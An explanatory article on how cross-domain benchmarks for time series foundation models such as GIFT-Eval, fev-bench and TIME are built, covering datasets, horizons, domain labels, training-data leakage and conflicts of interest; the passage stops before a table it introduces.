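# Cross-domain benchmarks for time series forecasting models: how they are built and how their results are averaged

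## What a general forecasting benchmark measures

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a building's electricity use every hour or a hospital's admissions every month. Forecasting a time series means estimating its next values from its past ones. Forecasters traditionally fitted or trained a separate model for each collection of series. Since about 2023, researchers have also pretrained single models on many series from many fields and then applied them to new series, usually without further training. Well-known examples of these time series foundation models are Google's TimesFM, Amazon's Chronos and Salesforce's Moirai.

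A forecasting benchmark consists of a fixed set of forecasting problems, a way of scoring each forecast and a way of combining the scores. Cross-domain benchmarks take their problems from several fields because foundation models are meant to work on data nobody chose in advance. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, note that independent public datasets for testing whether they do are scarce, so most comparisons rely on a few shared leaderboards. The leaderboard with the most entries, that of the GIFT-Eval benchmark, listed 128 in early September 2026 and 170 by mid-November. Many of these entries are no longer single models. The top ten in September were all agentic pipelines, systems that select or combine several forecasters for each series.

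### One client's electricity meter

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) includes a public dataset of the electricity consumption of 370 individual clients. The sequence of hourly readings from one client's meter is called a series.

The frequency of a series is the spacing of its observations, here one hour. GIFT-Eval also contains the same consumption data at 15-minute, daily and weekly frequencies. The horizon, or prediction length, is the number of future steps a model must forecast. GIFT-Eval sets three horizons for the hourly data: 48 steps (two days), 480 (20 days) and 720 (30 days). In the 15-minute data, 48 steps cover only half a day.

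History length, also called context length, is the number of past steps a model receives as input, and it varies a lot between models. Sikder and Pillutla list settings for open models on GIFT-Eval, where Chronos-Bolt receives up to 2,048 steps and TimesFM-2.5 up to 15,360. With hourly data, that is roughly 12 weeks for Chronos-Bolt and 21 months for TimesFM-2.5, if the record goes back that far.

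A variate is one measured variable. The client's series has a single variate, consumption, so it is univariate. A weather station that logs temperature, pressure and humidity together produces a multivariate series. The Jena weather data in GIFT-Eval has 21 variates. The 370 electricity clients could form one series with 370 variates, but GIFT-Eval treats them as 370 separate univariate series.

Covariates are extra inputs that help the forecast but are not themselves forecast. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. A static covariate, such as a client's location, does not change over time. A known dynamic covariate, such as a calendar of public holidays, changes over time, but its future values are available in advance. A past-only covariate, such as measured outdoor temperature, is known only up to the time of the forecast.

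These pieces fit into one expression. Let y be the client's consumption, z the covariates, l the history length, h the horizon and t the present hour. The model has to estimate

p( y[t+1 … t+h] | y[t−l+1 … t], z[t−l+1 … t+h] )

which is the probability distribution of the next h readings, given the last l readings and whatever covariates are available. The index on z runs past t because some covariates are known ahead of time.

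A model can produce two kinds of forecast. A point forecast gives one number for each future hour, such as 50 kilowatt-hours at six tomorrow evening. A probabilistic forecast describes the range of likely values, usually through quantiles. If the 0.1 quantile for that hour is 42 and the 0.9 quantile is 61, the model assigns a 10% chance to consumption below 42 and a 10% chance to consumption above 61. Fev-bench and GIFT-Eval score both kinds, and fev-bench uses nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. The distinction matters to a grid operator, who has to keep reserves for evenings of unusually high consumption as well as average ones.

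In zero-shot forecasting, the model has not trained on the dataset it is forecasting. It takes the history of a series as input and returns a forecast without changing its parameters. Classical statistical methods such as ARIMA instead estimate their parameters from the history of each series. The deep learning models in GIFT-Eval's original comparison needed a separate training run for each task.

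A forecast is zero-shot only if the model was not trained on the benchmark's series, and nobody can check this from the forecasts alone. Shchur and colleagues distinguish between training on the early part of those series and training on the stretch used for testing. Both violate the condition, but the second also directly inflates the score. fev-bench therefore requires contributors to declare, for each pretrained model and task, whether any part of the dataset at that frequency was in the training data. It does not count training on the same data at a different frequency as a violation.

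### The rolling-origin test

One forecast for one client would be weak evidence, because the client might have been on holiday that week. Benchmarks therefore repeat the forecast at several points in time, a procedure called a rolling-origin test.

The evaluator holds back the end of the series and sets a cutoff, called the origin, where the held-back stretch begins. The model receives the readings up to the cutoff and forecasts the next 48 hours, and the evaluation code compares that forecast with the actual readings. The cutoff then moves forward, the readings it passes join the available history, and the model forecasts again. This repeats until the held-back stretch runs out. A foundation model in zero-shot use isn't trained on the new readings between forecasts and only receives them as input.

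GIFT-Eval holds back the final 10% of the data for testing, and its test windows do not overlap. If the client's record covers one year, or 8,760 hours, the last 10% is 876 hours. That is enough for 18 windows at a horizon of 48 hours, with 12 hours left over, but only one window at a horizon of 720 hours. The TIME benchmark (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same non-overlapping scheme. Its number of windows per series is W = ⌊L/H⌋, the length of the test stretch (L) divided by the horizon (H), rounded down.

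Shchur and colleagues set the number of evaluation windows by the size of the dataset. In fev-bench, a dataset with fewer than 10 series gets up to 20 windows, one with 10 to 2,000 series gets up to 10, and a larger one gets a single window. A dataset of 370 hourly electricity series would therefore get at most 10. They reason that a dataset with few series needs more repetitions for a stable result, while one with thousands of series provides plenty of forecasts in a single window and takes a lot of compute to run. They also require at least 2H + 1 past observations before the first window, where H is the forecast horizon.

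Under every scheme, the evaluator averages the errors over windows and series to get one error for each model on each problem. Every ranking is computed from these averaged errors.

### Why one suite has 23, 28 or 55 datasets

A benchmark is a set of forecasting problems, called tasks, plus the procedure for evaluating models on them and aggregating the results. In TIME, a task is a dataset and a horizon. Shchur and colleagues also include everything else that determines how the forecast is made and scored: the cutoffs, the columns to be forecast, the covariates and the error measure. GIFT-Eval's equivalent is the configuration, a combination of dataset, frequency and horizon.

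Benchmarks define "dataset" differently. TIME (Qiao et al.) counts the same underlying data at two frequencies as two datasets, while GIFT-Eval (Aksu et al.) counts it as one. The electricity data, for example, comes in four frequencies. The 15-minute and hourly versions each have three horizons, while the daily and weekly versions have only the short one. That makes eight tasks, which come from four datasets by TIME's definition and one by GIFT-Eval's.

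GIFT-Eval as a whole has 97 tasks, and nobody disputes that number. Published counts of its datasets differ:

- Shchur and colleagues list 55, counting every pairing of a dataset with a frequency. Each pairing has one short-horizon task. The remaining 42 tasks are medium and long horizons on 21 of the same pairings.
- Sikder and Pillutla count 28. They ignore frequency for data such as electricity, but they keep the six parts of the M4 forecasting competition (yearly, quarterly, monthly, weekly, daily and hourly) as six datasets.
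- Aksu and colleagues give 23, of which 15 are univariate and eight multivariate. Merging the six M4 parts into one turns 28 into exactly this number.

The fourth figure is the number of sources, where a source is the original data collection from which one or more tasks come. Besides the M4 parts, GIFT-Eval has two datasets of electricity transformer temperatures (ETT), three from one collection of business and IT monitoring data (BizITObs) and two from one archive of data centre workloads (Bitbrains). Sikder and Pillutla merge each of these groups as well, which removes four more datasets and leaves 19 sources. This is the relevant figure for judging how much independent evidence a suite contains, because a model that does well on one task from a collection tends to do well on the others.

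Dataset counts differ for other benchmarks too. fev-bench lists 96 datasets, which Sikder and Pillutla group into 39 families. They also count 39 datasets in TIME, where Qiao and colleagues count 50. The rule about frequencies presumably explains part of that difference.

### From the M4 competition to TIME

Early deep learning studies of forecasting had no common test. According to Qiao and colleagues, each study typically used four to six datasets, and the selection and protocol varied between studies. The M4 competition of 2018 changed this by providing many univariate series on which researchers could compare neural networks with statistical methods. The series have short forecast horizons, and many are economic or financial. GIFT-Eval still includes them.

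Two collections followed in 2021. The Monash archive gathered univariate datasets from seven domains, with short horizons and frequencies from seconds to years. The long-horizon suite, usually abbreviated LTSF (Qiao and colleagues write LSF), developed alongside a new family of transformer models. It is multivariate, covers fewer domains and has long horizons, often 720 steps. It became the most widely used test in the field because it was small and easy to run. Most later suites took data from one or both collections.

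Testing a foundation model across different kinds of forecasting used to require more than one benchmark. When researchers at Salesforce introduced Moirai, they tested it on LTSF for long horizons and on Monash for univariate series, since no single suite covered both. Aksu and colleagues, also mostly at Salesforce, built GIFT-Eval in 2024 to cover both. It contains about 144,000 series from ten public collections, including Monash, and spans seven domains and ten frequencies. They also published pretraining data that does not overlap with the test data.

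Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, followed with BOOM in 2025. BOOM is narrower, since its series are all measurements of running software, but much larger, with 2,554 series and 6,750 evaluation units by Sikder and Pillutla's count.

A team mostly at Amazon published fev-bench later in 2025 and revised it in 2026. It reuses data from Monash, GIFT-Eval and BOOM and adds datasets from Kaggle competitions and specialist repositories. It differs from earlier benchmarks mainly in its covariates, and it restores those that benchmark collections had dropped from popular retail datasets such as M5 and Rossmann. Shchur and colleagues also avoid reusing one dataset at several horizons, so fev-bench has almost as many datasets as tasks. A subset of 20 tasks, fev-bench-mini, is for quick tests during development.

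Qiao and colleagues built TIME (2026) in response to this reuse of datasets. They argue that old public datasets have probably entered the training data of many models, and that reusing them has narrowed what benchmarks cover. They collected 50 datasets from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and competitions, choosing ones that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. They then chose forecast horizons to suit each application.

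The table compares the suites. Most of the counts come from Shchur and colleagues, but BOOM's size comes from Sikder and Pillutla, and TIME's task count comes from Qiao and colleagues.

| Suite | Year | Datasets | Tasks | Multivariate tasks | Tasks with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash | 2021 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| LTSF | 2021 | 9 | 36 | 9 datasets | 0 |
| GIFT-Eval | 2024 | 23, 28 or 55 | 97 | 43 | 0 |
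| BOOM | 2025 | 2,554 series | 6,750 units | – | 0 |
| fev-bench | 2025 | 96 | 100 | 35 | 46 |
| TIME | 2026 | 50 | 98 | 36 datasets | 0 |

Two entries in the multivariate column appear to count datasets rather than tasks. Shchur and colleagues list nine multivariate tasks for LTSF, but Aksu and colleagues class the whole suite as multivariate, so the nine must be datasets. The 36 for TIME comes from a count that gives TIME 50 tasks, one per dataset, while Qiao and colleagues give 98 tasks. The 43 for GIFT-Eval are tasks, but they come from only eight datasets.

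### From meter readings to a ranking

In September 2026, GIFT-Eval's leaderboard covered 97 tasks and 128 entries, which gives 12,416 separate errors for each error measure, but visitors see a single ranked list. The people who build and run the benchmark make all the decisions involved in turning raw data, such as electricity meter readings, into that list.

Benchmark designers first choose the datasets and give each one a domain label. For example, a dataset of electricity use by 370 clients is labelled "energy". Next they set the frequency and the horizon, and either fix the history length or leave it to whoever submits the model. They also decide whether related measurements form one multivariate series or many univariate ones, and whether the model may use covariates such as temperature. Models can run on the task once these choices are made.

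To score the forecasts, the evaluator needs an error measure that puts all series on a common scale, because the electricity consumption of a large factory and a small flat differs by orders of magnitude. Evaluators usually compare the model's error with that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier (for hourly electricity, the same hour on the previous day). They then combine the scaled errors from all tasks into one number per model. Some rules average the model's rank among its competitors, and others average the size of its errors.

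Leaderboard operators may break results down by domain, frequency or the shape of the series, and each breakdown is a ranking based on fewer tasks. They can also report how large the gap between two entries must be before the datasets provide enough evidence of a difference, or publish the ranking without that information.

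## Choosing datasets and labelling their domains

Benchmark builders can reuse datasets that forecasting researchers have already published or look for data that forecasters have rarely used. Reuse takes little effort and keeps results comparable with earlier studies, but model developers train on the same public data. New data reduces that problem but takes much more preparation. GIFT-Eval and most of fev-bench rely on reuse, while TIME relies on newly gathered data.

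### Reusing public collections

Aksu and colleagues took GIFT-Eval's test data from ten public sources, including the Monash archive, a Kaggle competition on restaurant visitors, a library of city traffic data and the UCI repository, which holds electricity readings from 370 clients. Well-known papers on forecasting models had already used several of the datasets for testing. Some had also been part of LOTSA, a training corpus of about 231 billion observations that Salesforce researchers had assembled for their model, Moirai. Aksu and colleagues removed these datasets from the corpus to use them for testing, but the original Moirai had already trained on them.

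Shchur and colleagues chose fev-bench's tasks by field of application, following surveys of what forecasters work on. Of the 100 tasks, 21 use data from GIFT-Eval, 20 come from forecasting competitions and 15 come from Datadog's BOOM. The rest come from collections of energy, economic, health and miscellaneous data. Shchur and colleagues left out data recorded more often than once a minute, such as brain recordings and industrial sensor readings, because people mostly use it to detect anomalies or classify signals. All 96 datasets were already public, but by their count, researchers had rarely or never used 40 of them to evaluate pretrained models.

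### How TIME screens new data

Qiao and colleagues gathered data that no benchmark had cleaned before, so they built a screening process with a manual stage, an automatic stage and a final review.

In the manual stage, they check that a candidate dataset has valid timestamps and a regular frequency, and describes something one could sensibly forecast. They discard series that are too short for their frequency and variables irrelevant to the application. They then plot the data and remove variates that are constant, lack any clear pattern or have too many gaps. If a record is poor overall, they look for a shorter usable stretch.

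The automatic stage has five steps. In the first, the software inserts missing timestamps and moves misaligned ones to the nearest regular time, so an hourly reading stamped 14:03 becomes the 14:00 reading.

In the second step, the software applies fixed rules to flag variates that have too many missing values, have too few observations, or barely change. A variate counts as barely changing if its five most common values make up most of the observations, or if its normalised entropy (a measure of how evenly its values are spread) falls below a threshold.

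The third step is the Ljung-Box test, which looks for white noise, meaning a series whose past values are uncorrelated with its later ones. The test statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k² / (n − k), summed over lags k = 1 to K

where n is the number of observations and r_k is the correlation between the series and itself k steps earlier. If the series is white noise, all the r_k are close to zero and Q is small. With ten lags, white noise gives a Q above 18.3 only about 5% of the time, so a larger value is evidence of a pattern. Qiao and colleagues mark variates that look like white noise for removal. The test only picks up linear dependence. Daily share returns, for example, have almost no autocorrelation, yet calm and turbulent periods cluster together, and a probabilistic forecast can make use of that.

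The fourth step removes extreme values. For each point, the software computes the median and the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of the surrounding window. If the value lies more than nine interquartile ranges from the median, the software treats it as an error and replaces it with the last valid observation. Suppose a client's electricity readings have a local median of 50 kilowatt-hours and quartiles of 45 and 55. The limits are then −40 and 140, so the software keeps a spike to 130 but replaces a reading of 5,000. Qiao and colleagues set the limits this wide to keep real spikes and remove only technical faults.

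In the fifth step, the software computes the correlation between every pair of variates and flags pairs above a threshold as possible duplicates.

The software repairs timestamps and outliers but only flags other problems, which it lists in a summary for each dataset. People then decide what to remove, using domain knowledge and analysis by a large language model. Qiao and colleagues give an example of why a person needs to make the final decision. If the numbers of free spaces in several car parks rise and fall together, some of the series are redundant and can be removed. Macroeconomic indicators also move together, but they are kept because their correlation is part of how an economy works.

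This screening gives TIME cleaner data than GIFT-Eval and fev-bench inherit from older collections, but it can also flag series that matter in practice. Sales of a spare part that sells zero, one or two units a day would fail the rule on common values, although shops often have to forecast such products. A reviewer can overrule the flag, but the process still favours series that look predictable, so TIME's scores describe how models perform on data that people have judged worth forecasting.

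### How many datasets each domain has

Shchur and colleagues sorted the datasets of all three suites into the same seven domains and counted the same data at different frequencies as separate datasets. The percentages give each domain's share of each suite.

| Domain | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16 (29%) | 4 (8%) | 26 (27%) |
| Nature | 9 (16%) | 16 (32%) | 5 (5%) |
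| Cloud computing | 8 (15%) | 3 (6%) | 20 (21%) |
| Mobility | 7 (13%) | 4 (8%) | 7 (7%) |
| Economics | 6 (11%) | 14 (28%) | 10 (10%) |
| Healthcare | 5 (9%) | 3 (6%) | 8 (8%) |
| Retail | 4 (7%) | 6 (12%) | 20 (21%) |
| Total | 55 | 50 | 96 |

Nature and economics make up 60% of TIME but only 16% of fev-bench, where energy, cloud computing and retail account for more than two thirds. Overall scores on the two suites therefore weight the fields very differently. The number of domains is also a choice, since Qiao and colleagues themselves divide TIME into eight.

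A domain's share of a benchmark also depends on whether one counts datasets, series or observations. In GIFT-Eval, economics has 11% of the datasets but 69% of the series, because it consists of nearly 100,000 short series. Energy has only 1.4% of the series, but they are long and contain 47% of all observations. When a benchmark's description gives only the total number of series, such as GIFT-Eval's "144,000 time series", most of them may come from a single domain.

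### What the labels contain

A domain label may cover only a handful of sources that happened to be available, even though it suggests a sample from the whole field. The table lists the sources behind each label in the two suites that mostly reuse public data.

| Domain | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Consumption of 370 clients, 137 solar plants, two transformers | Electricity demand and prices, Texas grid data, solar and wind power, the same two transformers |
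| Nature | One weather station, one river, temperature and rainfall, air quality | The same weather station, air quality in one Italian city |
| Cloud computing | Business and IT monitoring, data centre workloads | Datadog monitoring data, Amazon database queries, business and IT monitoring |
| Mobility | Road and taxi traffic from three collections | The same three collections |
| Economics | The M4 competition | US and international macroeconomic data, tourism, CO2 emissions, life expectancy |
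| Healthcare | Hospital patient counts, COVID-19 deaths, US births | The same hospital counts, Riyadh admissions, influenza, UK COVID-19 data |
| Retail | Restaurant visitors, product sales, car parts | Store sales from several competitions, restaurant visitors, product sales, fashion trends |

GIFT-Eval's economics domain, labelled "Econ/Fin", consists entirely of data from the M4 competition. Its six datasets are M4's six parts, one per frequency, and their series add up to the 99,974 that Aksu and colleagues report for the domain. M4 also includes demographic and industrial series, so some of the data under this label is neither economic nor financial.

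The healthcare label in GIFT-Eval covers 1,036 series in five datasets. One dataset has 767 monthly series of hospital patient counts, and another has daily COVID-19 deaths for 266 places. The other three contain the same series, the number of births in the United States, at daily, weekly and monthly frequency. These three are therefore not independent of one another, and births are closer to demography than to medical care. A hospital planning its beds would learn more from fev-bench's two tasks on admissions in Riyadh than from GIFT-Eval's healthcare average.

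Energy is the largest domain in GIFT-Eval, but its 16 datasets cover only three kinds of data. Eight are readings from two electricity transformers, at four frequencies each. Four record the electricity consumption of 370 clients, and the other four record the output of 137 solar plants, which depends mostly on daylight and cloud cover and so resembles weather data. GIFT-Eval has no electricity prices or wind power, while fev-bench includes prices from five markets and output from 134 wind turbines. For some of its demand and solar tasks, fev-bench also supplies weather data as an extra input.

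The "nature" domain mainly covers weather, river flow and air quality. In GIFT-Eval, three of its nine datasets come from one weather station in Jena, Germany, three from the flow of the Saugeen River in Canada, and two from air quality readings. The ninth, a dataset of temperature and rainfall, contains nearly all of the domain's 32,618 series. In fev-bench, the whole domain comes from two locations, with three datasets from the Jena station and two from air quality sensors in an Italian city. A good score there is weak evidence that a model can forecast weather in the tropics, for example.

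fev-bench's cloud domain has a different kind of concentration. Fifteen of its 20 tasks come from BOOMLET, a small version of BOOM, and contain monitoring data from one company, Datadog. Each is a single multivariate series with between 21 and 100 variates. Shchur and colleagues excluded BOOMLET's data at intervals shorter than a minute, partly to avoid taking too much from a single source. Three more tasks count queries to Amazon Redshift, a database service run by the company where most of them worked. Both companies also have forecasting models on the leaderboard.

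fev-bench and GIFT-Eval also use the same seven mobility datasets: Seattle traffic sensor data at three frequencies, and the Shenzhen taxi data and M-DENSE at two frequencies each. If a model does well on mobility in both suites, the second result adds little to the first, apart from the effects of different horizons and test windows.

Domain labels also differ between suites. Aksu and colleagues classify births under healthcare, while Shchur and colleagues classify life expectancy under economics, along with CO2 emissions. A model's "healthcare" scores on different suites therefore measure its performance on different kinds of data.

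### How test data gets into training

A zero-shot test is hard to guarantee with public data because training corpora and benchmarks draw on the same archives. The abstract of *TempusBench*, an evaluation framework presented at a NeurIPS workshop, says the resulting contamination is pervasive and inflates estimates of zero-shot performance.

Following one benchmark's rules can break another's. The training corpus that Aksu and colleagues published, which leaves out GIFT-Eval's own test data, includes sales data from M5 and from Favorita, an Ecuadorian supermarket chain, as well as wind power data from the KDD Cup 2022 and three global energy forecasting competitions. fev-bench uses all of these as test data. A developer who uses only this approved corpus has trained a model on data from 15 of fev-bench's 100 tasks. Seven of those tasks use the data at the same frequency as the corpus, so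 they count as leaked. The other eight use it at different frequencies, which fev-bench's rule permits, although a weekly sales total is the sum of daily sales the model has trained on.

Aksu and colleagues also tried to measure how much leakage helps. They trained new versions of Moirai on the clean corpus and compared them with the original versions, which had trained on some of the test datasets. The clearest case is traffic at 323 sensors in Seattle, measured every five minutes. The figures below are CRPS, an error measure for probabilistic forecasts, divided by the CRPS of the seasonal naive forecast. Lower is better.

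| Moirai version | 4 hours ahead | 40 hours ahead | 60 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, clean | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Small, leaked | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Base, clean | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Base, leaked | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Large, clean | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Large, leaked | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

At 40 hours, leakage cuts error by 52% for the large model, 40% for the base model and only 7% for the small model. This fits the explanation that the models memorise training data, since a larger model can store more of it. Leakage can also distort a ranking, because the three clean models have nearly equal errors on this dataset while the errors of the leaked ones are far apart.

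Hourly M-DENSE traffic data shows a similar drop for the large model, from 0.45 to 0.23 at the medium horizon, but the effect is much weaker elsewhere. On restaurant visitors, product sales and most of the Shenzhen taxi data, the leaked and clean versions differ by at most a few hundredths. The exception is the base model on 15-minute taxi data at the medium horizon, where the error is 0.33 with leakage and 0.46 without it. On daily M-DENSE data, the leaked versions do worse, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Aksu and colleagues conclude that leakage helps in most cases and helps more at longer horizons, but nearly all the large gains come from two traffic datasets. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of leakage, because the two versions were trained on different corpora and could differ for other reasons.

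### Clean corpora, replaced scores and fresh data

GIFT-Eval's clean corpus has 88 datasets with about 230 billion observations. If every developer trained on it alone, differences in score would come from the models rather than their training data. But developers would have to retrain their models from scratch without any other data they have, including private data. Aksu and colleagues retrained only Moirai this way. They tested the public versions of Chronos, TimesFM and VisionTS, which had been trained on other corpora, so even the original comparison mixed clean results with ones possibly affected by leakage. For later entries, according to Shchur and colleagues, GIFT-Eval relies on developers to disclose their training data, and the leaderboard flags the affected results.

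When a model's training data reportedly overlaps with a fev-bench task, Shchur and colleagues replace the model's result on that task with that of Chronos-Bolt, a 2024 Amazon model that was not trained on any of the benchmark's data. The published results include 28 such replacements for Moirai-2.0, ten for TimesFM-2.5, eight each for Toto and FlowState, and one each for TiRex and Sundial.

They considered dropping the leaked tasks instead. Dropping them only for the affected model would mean that models were scored on different sets of tasks, so their scores would not be comparable. Dropping them for every model would permanently shrink the benchmark with each new submission that had leakage. Replacement avoids both problems, but part of a model's score then comes from another model. Moirai-2.0 wins 67.4% of its comparisons with other models and Chronos-Bolt wins 67.0%. These rates are close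 partly because replacement gives the two models identical scores on 28 of the 100 tasks.

Replacement also hurts a model that would have beaten Chronos-Bolt on a leaked task and helps one that would have done worse. Developers of models near the top therefore have the most to lose by reporting overlap, and nobody can check their reports. Shchur and colleagues say that detecting leakage automatically is an open research problem even for language models, and is harder still for numerical data.

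To see whether the replacements changed the ranking, they removed the ten tasks that had leaked into at least one model's training data and recalculated the results on the other 90. The order stayed the same, though TiRex's lead over TimesFM-2.5 in win rate narrowed from 3.4 percentage points to 2.0. They left Moirai-2.0, the model with the most reported leakage, out of this check because removing its 28 tasks as well would have shrunk the benchmark too much.

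Qiao and colleagues use fresh data in TIME to avoid leakage, but finding and screening 50 datasets is laborious. The protection is also temporary, because future developers can train on the data once it is online, as Shchur and colleagues point out. TIME then depends on self-reporting, like the other benchmarks. Some of the data may not have been entirely fresh, since part of it comes from government portals and open repositories, where anyone assembling a training corpus could have found it first.

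Because TIME uses fresh data, it helps check whether leakage explains the rankings on older suites. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex take the top three places on TIME and also lead fev-bench. If leakage explained their lead on public data, they should rank lower on TIME. Qiao and colleagues see this result as evidence that recent models have really improved. Leakage may still affect individual tasks, but it is unlikely to explain the top of the ranking.

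A benchmark can also keep its test data secret, as Kaggle competitions do. The organisers then have to limit how often developers submit, because they could otherwise work out the answers from repeated scores. The organisers also cannot publish errors for individual series, so researchers don't find out where their models fail.

### Live forecasting

Nobody can train on data that does not exist yet. A live benchmark collects forecasts first and scores them once the actual values arrive.

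*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is such a benchmark, with 17 datasets in 11 domains. Its software regularly downloads new observations from public sources, including river flow from the US Geological Survey, available bikes in New York's bike-share scheme, Wikipedia page views and news volume. As with other benchmarks, the domain labels need care, because "finance" here means prices from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and CoinGecko, a site that tracks cryptocurrencies. By Wen and colleagues' count, two other live benchmarks from 2026 each cover a single domain, TS-Arena with three datasets and Impermanent with one.

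Models join a live benchmark at different times, and one that joins late may have been trained on data from earlier rounds. Wen and colleagues therefore score each model only on values released after it joined. Because two models may then be scored on different periods, one calm and one turbulent, the team publishes separate rankings for fixed days, weeks and months, and compares pairs of models only on tasks that both have forecast.

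Their first results cover eight foundation models and four classical methods over about a month in mid-2026. The table shows how some of them ranked on average among the 12, first for point forecasts (root mean squared error) and then for probabilistic forecasts (CRPS).

| Model | Point forecasts | Probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
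| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |

Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 rank highest by CRPS among the foundation models on GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME. On live data, they have the worst CRPS ranks of the eight foundation models, and TimesFM-2.5 does worse than ARIMA, a classical method. Wen and colleagues attribute this to drift, arguing that the models that lead on fixed test data perform badly when conditions change.

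The evidence for that explanation is thin. The same three models come first, second and third for point forecasts, which drift should also have hurt. In Wen and colleagues' own weekly rankings, Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS each led on CRPS at some point over four consecutive weeks, although the first three had supposedly dropped to the bottom. A technical cause is also possible. If a model returns only point forecasts, the scoring software treats them as having no uncertainty, and CRPS penalises overconfident forecasts. If the software failed to read some models' quantiles, those models would show this same combination of good point scores and poor probabilistic ones.

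Live testing prevents leakage better than any other remedy, but it yields little evidence each month. Wen and colleagues reported results for only ten of their 17 datasets, because the other seven had gaps in data collection. One dataset is annual, so it produces a new value to score only once a year. Shchur and colleagues add that developers can't wait months to test a change to their model, and regard live benchmarks as a complement to fixed ones.

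### Companies that build both benchmarks and models

Salesforce has both a benchmark, GIFT-Eval, and a model that competes on it, Moirai. Amazon likewise has fev-bench and Chronos, and Datadog has BOOM and Toto, which it introduced in the same paper. Forecasting companies are well placed to build benchmarks because they know the applications and have the computing resources. But a company that builds a benchmark also chooses its datasets, baselines and leakage rules, and can unintentionally favour its own model.

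In the original GIFT-Eval comparison, the large version of Moirai ranked first among the foundation models and second overall, behind a deep learning model trained separately for each task. Aksu and colleagues tried four history lengths to find the best one for Moirai. They ran TimesFM with a fixed 512 steps because it had been trained with no more than 512, but Moirai still received tuning that TimesFM did not. They were stricter about leakage with Moirai, their own model, than with the others. They state that they retrained it on clean data, and they published the results affected by leakage for comparison.

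The builders of fev-bench overlap even more with the competitors. Seven of its eight authors also co-wrote the paper on Chronos-2, which ranks first, and the eighth co-wrote the paper on the original Chronos. The benchmark replaces scores on leaked tasks with those of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt. Its main novelty is tasks with covariates, which favour the few models that can use them, chiefly Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. One of the authors now works at Prior Labs, which developed TabPFN-TS. The fev-bench paper lists these affiliations but has no conflict-of-interest statement. Shchur and colleagues have published their code and raw results, so others can check the scores.

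In their conflict-of-interest statement, Qiao and colleagues say that two of them work at Datadog, whose model Toto they evaluate, and that the rest have no financial or substantive conflicts. The statement covers their employment more fully than their work on other models and benchmarks. Two of the academic authors, Yong Liu and Mingsheng Long, helped create Sundial, another model in the comparison. Chenghao Liu, who joined Datadog after finishing the work, had earlier worked on GIFT-Eval and Moirai at Salesforce.

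The best protection against a builder's bias is a result on someone else's benchmark. In Wen and colleagues' comparison of the eight foundation models, Chronos-2 ranks first by CRPS on two fixed suites from other builders, GIFT-Eval and TIME, as well as on Amazon's own fev-bench, so Amazon's choice of datasets cannot be the only reason for its lead. Toto and Moirai-2.0 have no comparable record on these suites. On fev-bench, Toto ranks fifth by win rate, even though 15 of the tasks use data from its developer, Datadog, and Moirai-2.0 ranks seventh.

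## Setting frequency, horizon and history length

After choosing the datasets, benchmark builders set each task's frequency and horizon, and sometimes the history length. They count horizon and history in steps, and a step can last ten seconds or a year. A horizon of 720 steps is two hours of ten-second data but almost two years of daily data.

### What changes with frequency

GIFT-Eval and fev-bench both include about two years of readings from two electricity transformers (ETT) at four frequencies. The table shows how the record changes with frequency, using the lengths in fev-bench.

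| Frequency | Observations per series | Steps in a day | Steps in a week | Time covered by 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 69,680 | 96 | 672 | 12 hours |
| Hourly | 17,420 | 24 | 168 | 2 days |
| Daily | 724 | 1 | 7 | 7 weeks |
| Weekly | 103 | – | 1 | 11 months |

The seasonal period, the number of steps after which a pattern repeats, depends on the frequency. A model has to recognise a daily cycle of 96 steps in the 15-minute data and 24 steps in the hourly data. The daily data has no daily cycle, only weekly and yearly patterns.

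Averaging several readings also reduces noise, because random errors partly cancel. If the errors in 24 hourly readings are independent and have the same standard deviation, taking the daily average divides that standard deviation by √24, or about 4.9.

A lower frequency also leaves fewer observations. fev-bench's weekly solar data has only 52 per plant. Models receive the first 39 weeks and forecast the last 13, so they must forecast a season that does not appear in the history they were given.

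Aksu and colleagues measured how regular GIFT-Eval's series are at each frequency. Series recorded every few seconds or minutes had the weakest seasonal patterns, while quarterly and yearly series had the strongest trends. Part of this difference may come from the method, which used only the last 500 observations of each series. For ten-second data, that is 83 minutes, too short to show a daily cycle. The kind of data also differs, since all the quarterly and yearly series come from the M4 competition and all the ten-second series from IT monitoring.

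### Resampling one record into several datasets

Benchmark builders can resample a high-frequency series into a lower-frequency one by summing or averaging consecutive values. In GIFT-Eval, 27 of the 55 pairings of dataset and frequency are additional versions of data already in the suite. In fev-bench, the electricity transformer data and the Texas grid data each appear at four frequencies, and each version is a separate task.

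TIME contains fewer such versions. Qiao and colleagues derived its hourly data on ocean currents, chlorophyll and water temperature from records taken every few minutes. But the 5-, 10-, 15- and 20-minute datasets on ocean currents come from different measuring stations, so they overlap less than versions of a single record would. Resampling can also make data usable. For example, the team reduced per-second sensor readings from a metro train's compressor to one value every five minutes.

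A coarser version of a series poses a different forecasting problem, with different cycles and fewer observations, but it covers the same events. A heatwave that raises hourly electricity demand also raises the daily and weekly totals, so a model that handles it well can score better on several tasks at once.

The table counts datasets by frequency and counts each version of a dataset separately. The GIFT-Eval and fev-bench figures come from Shchur and colleagues, and the TIME figures come from Qiao and colleagues.

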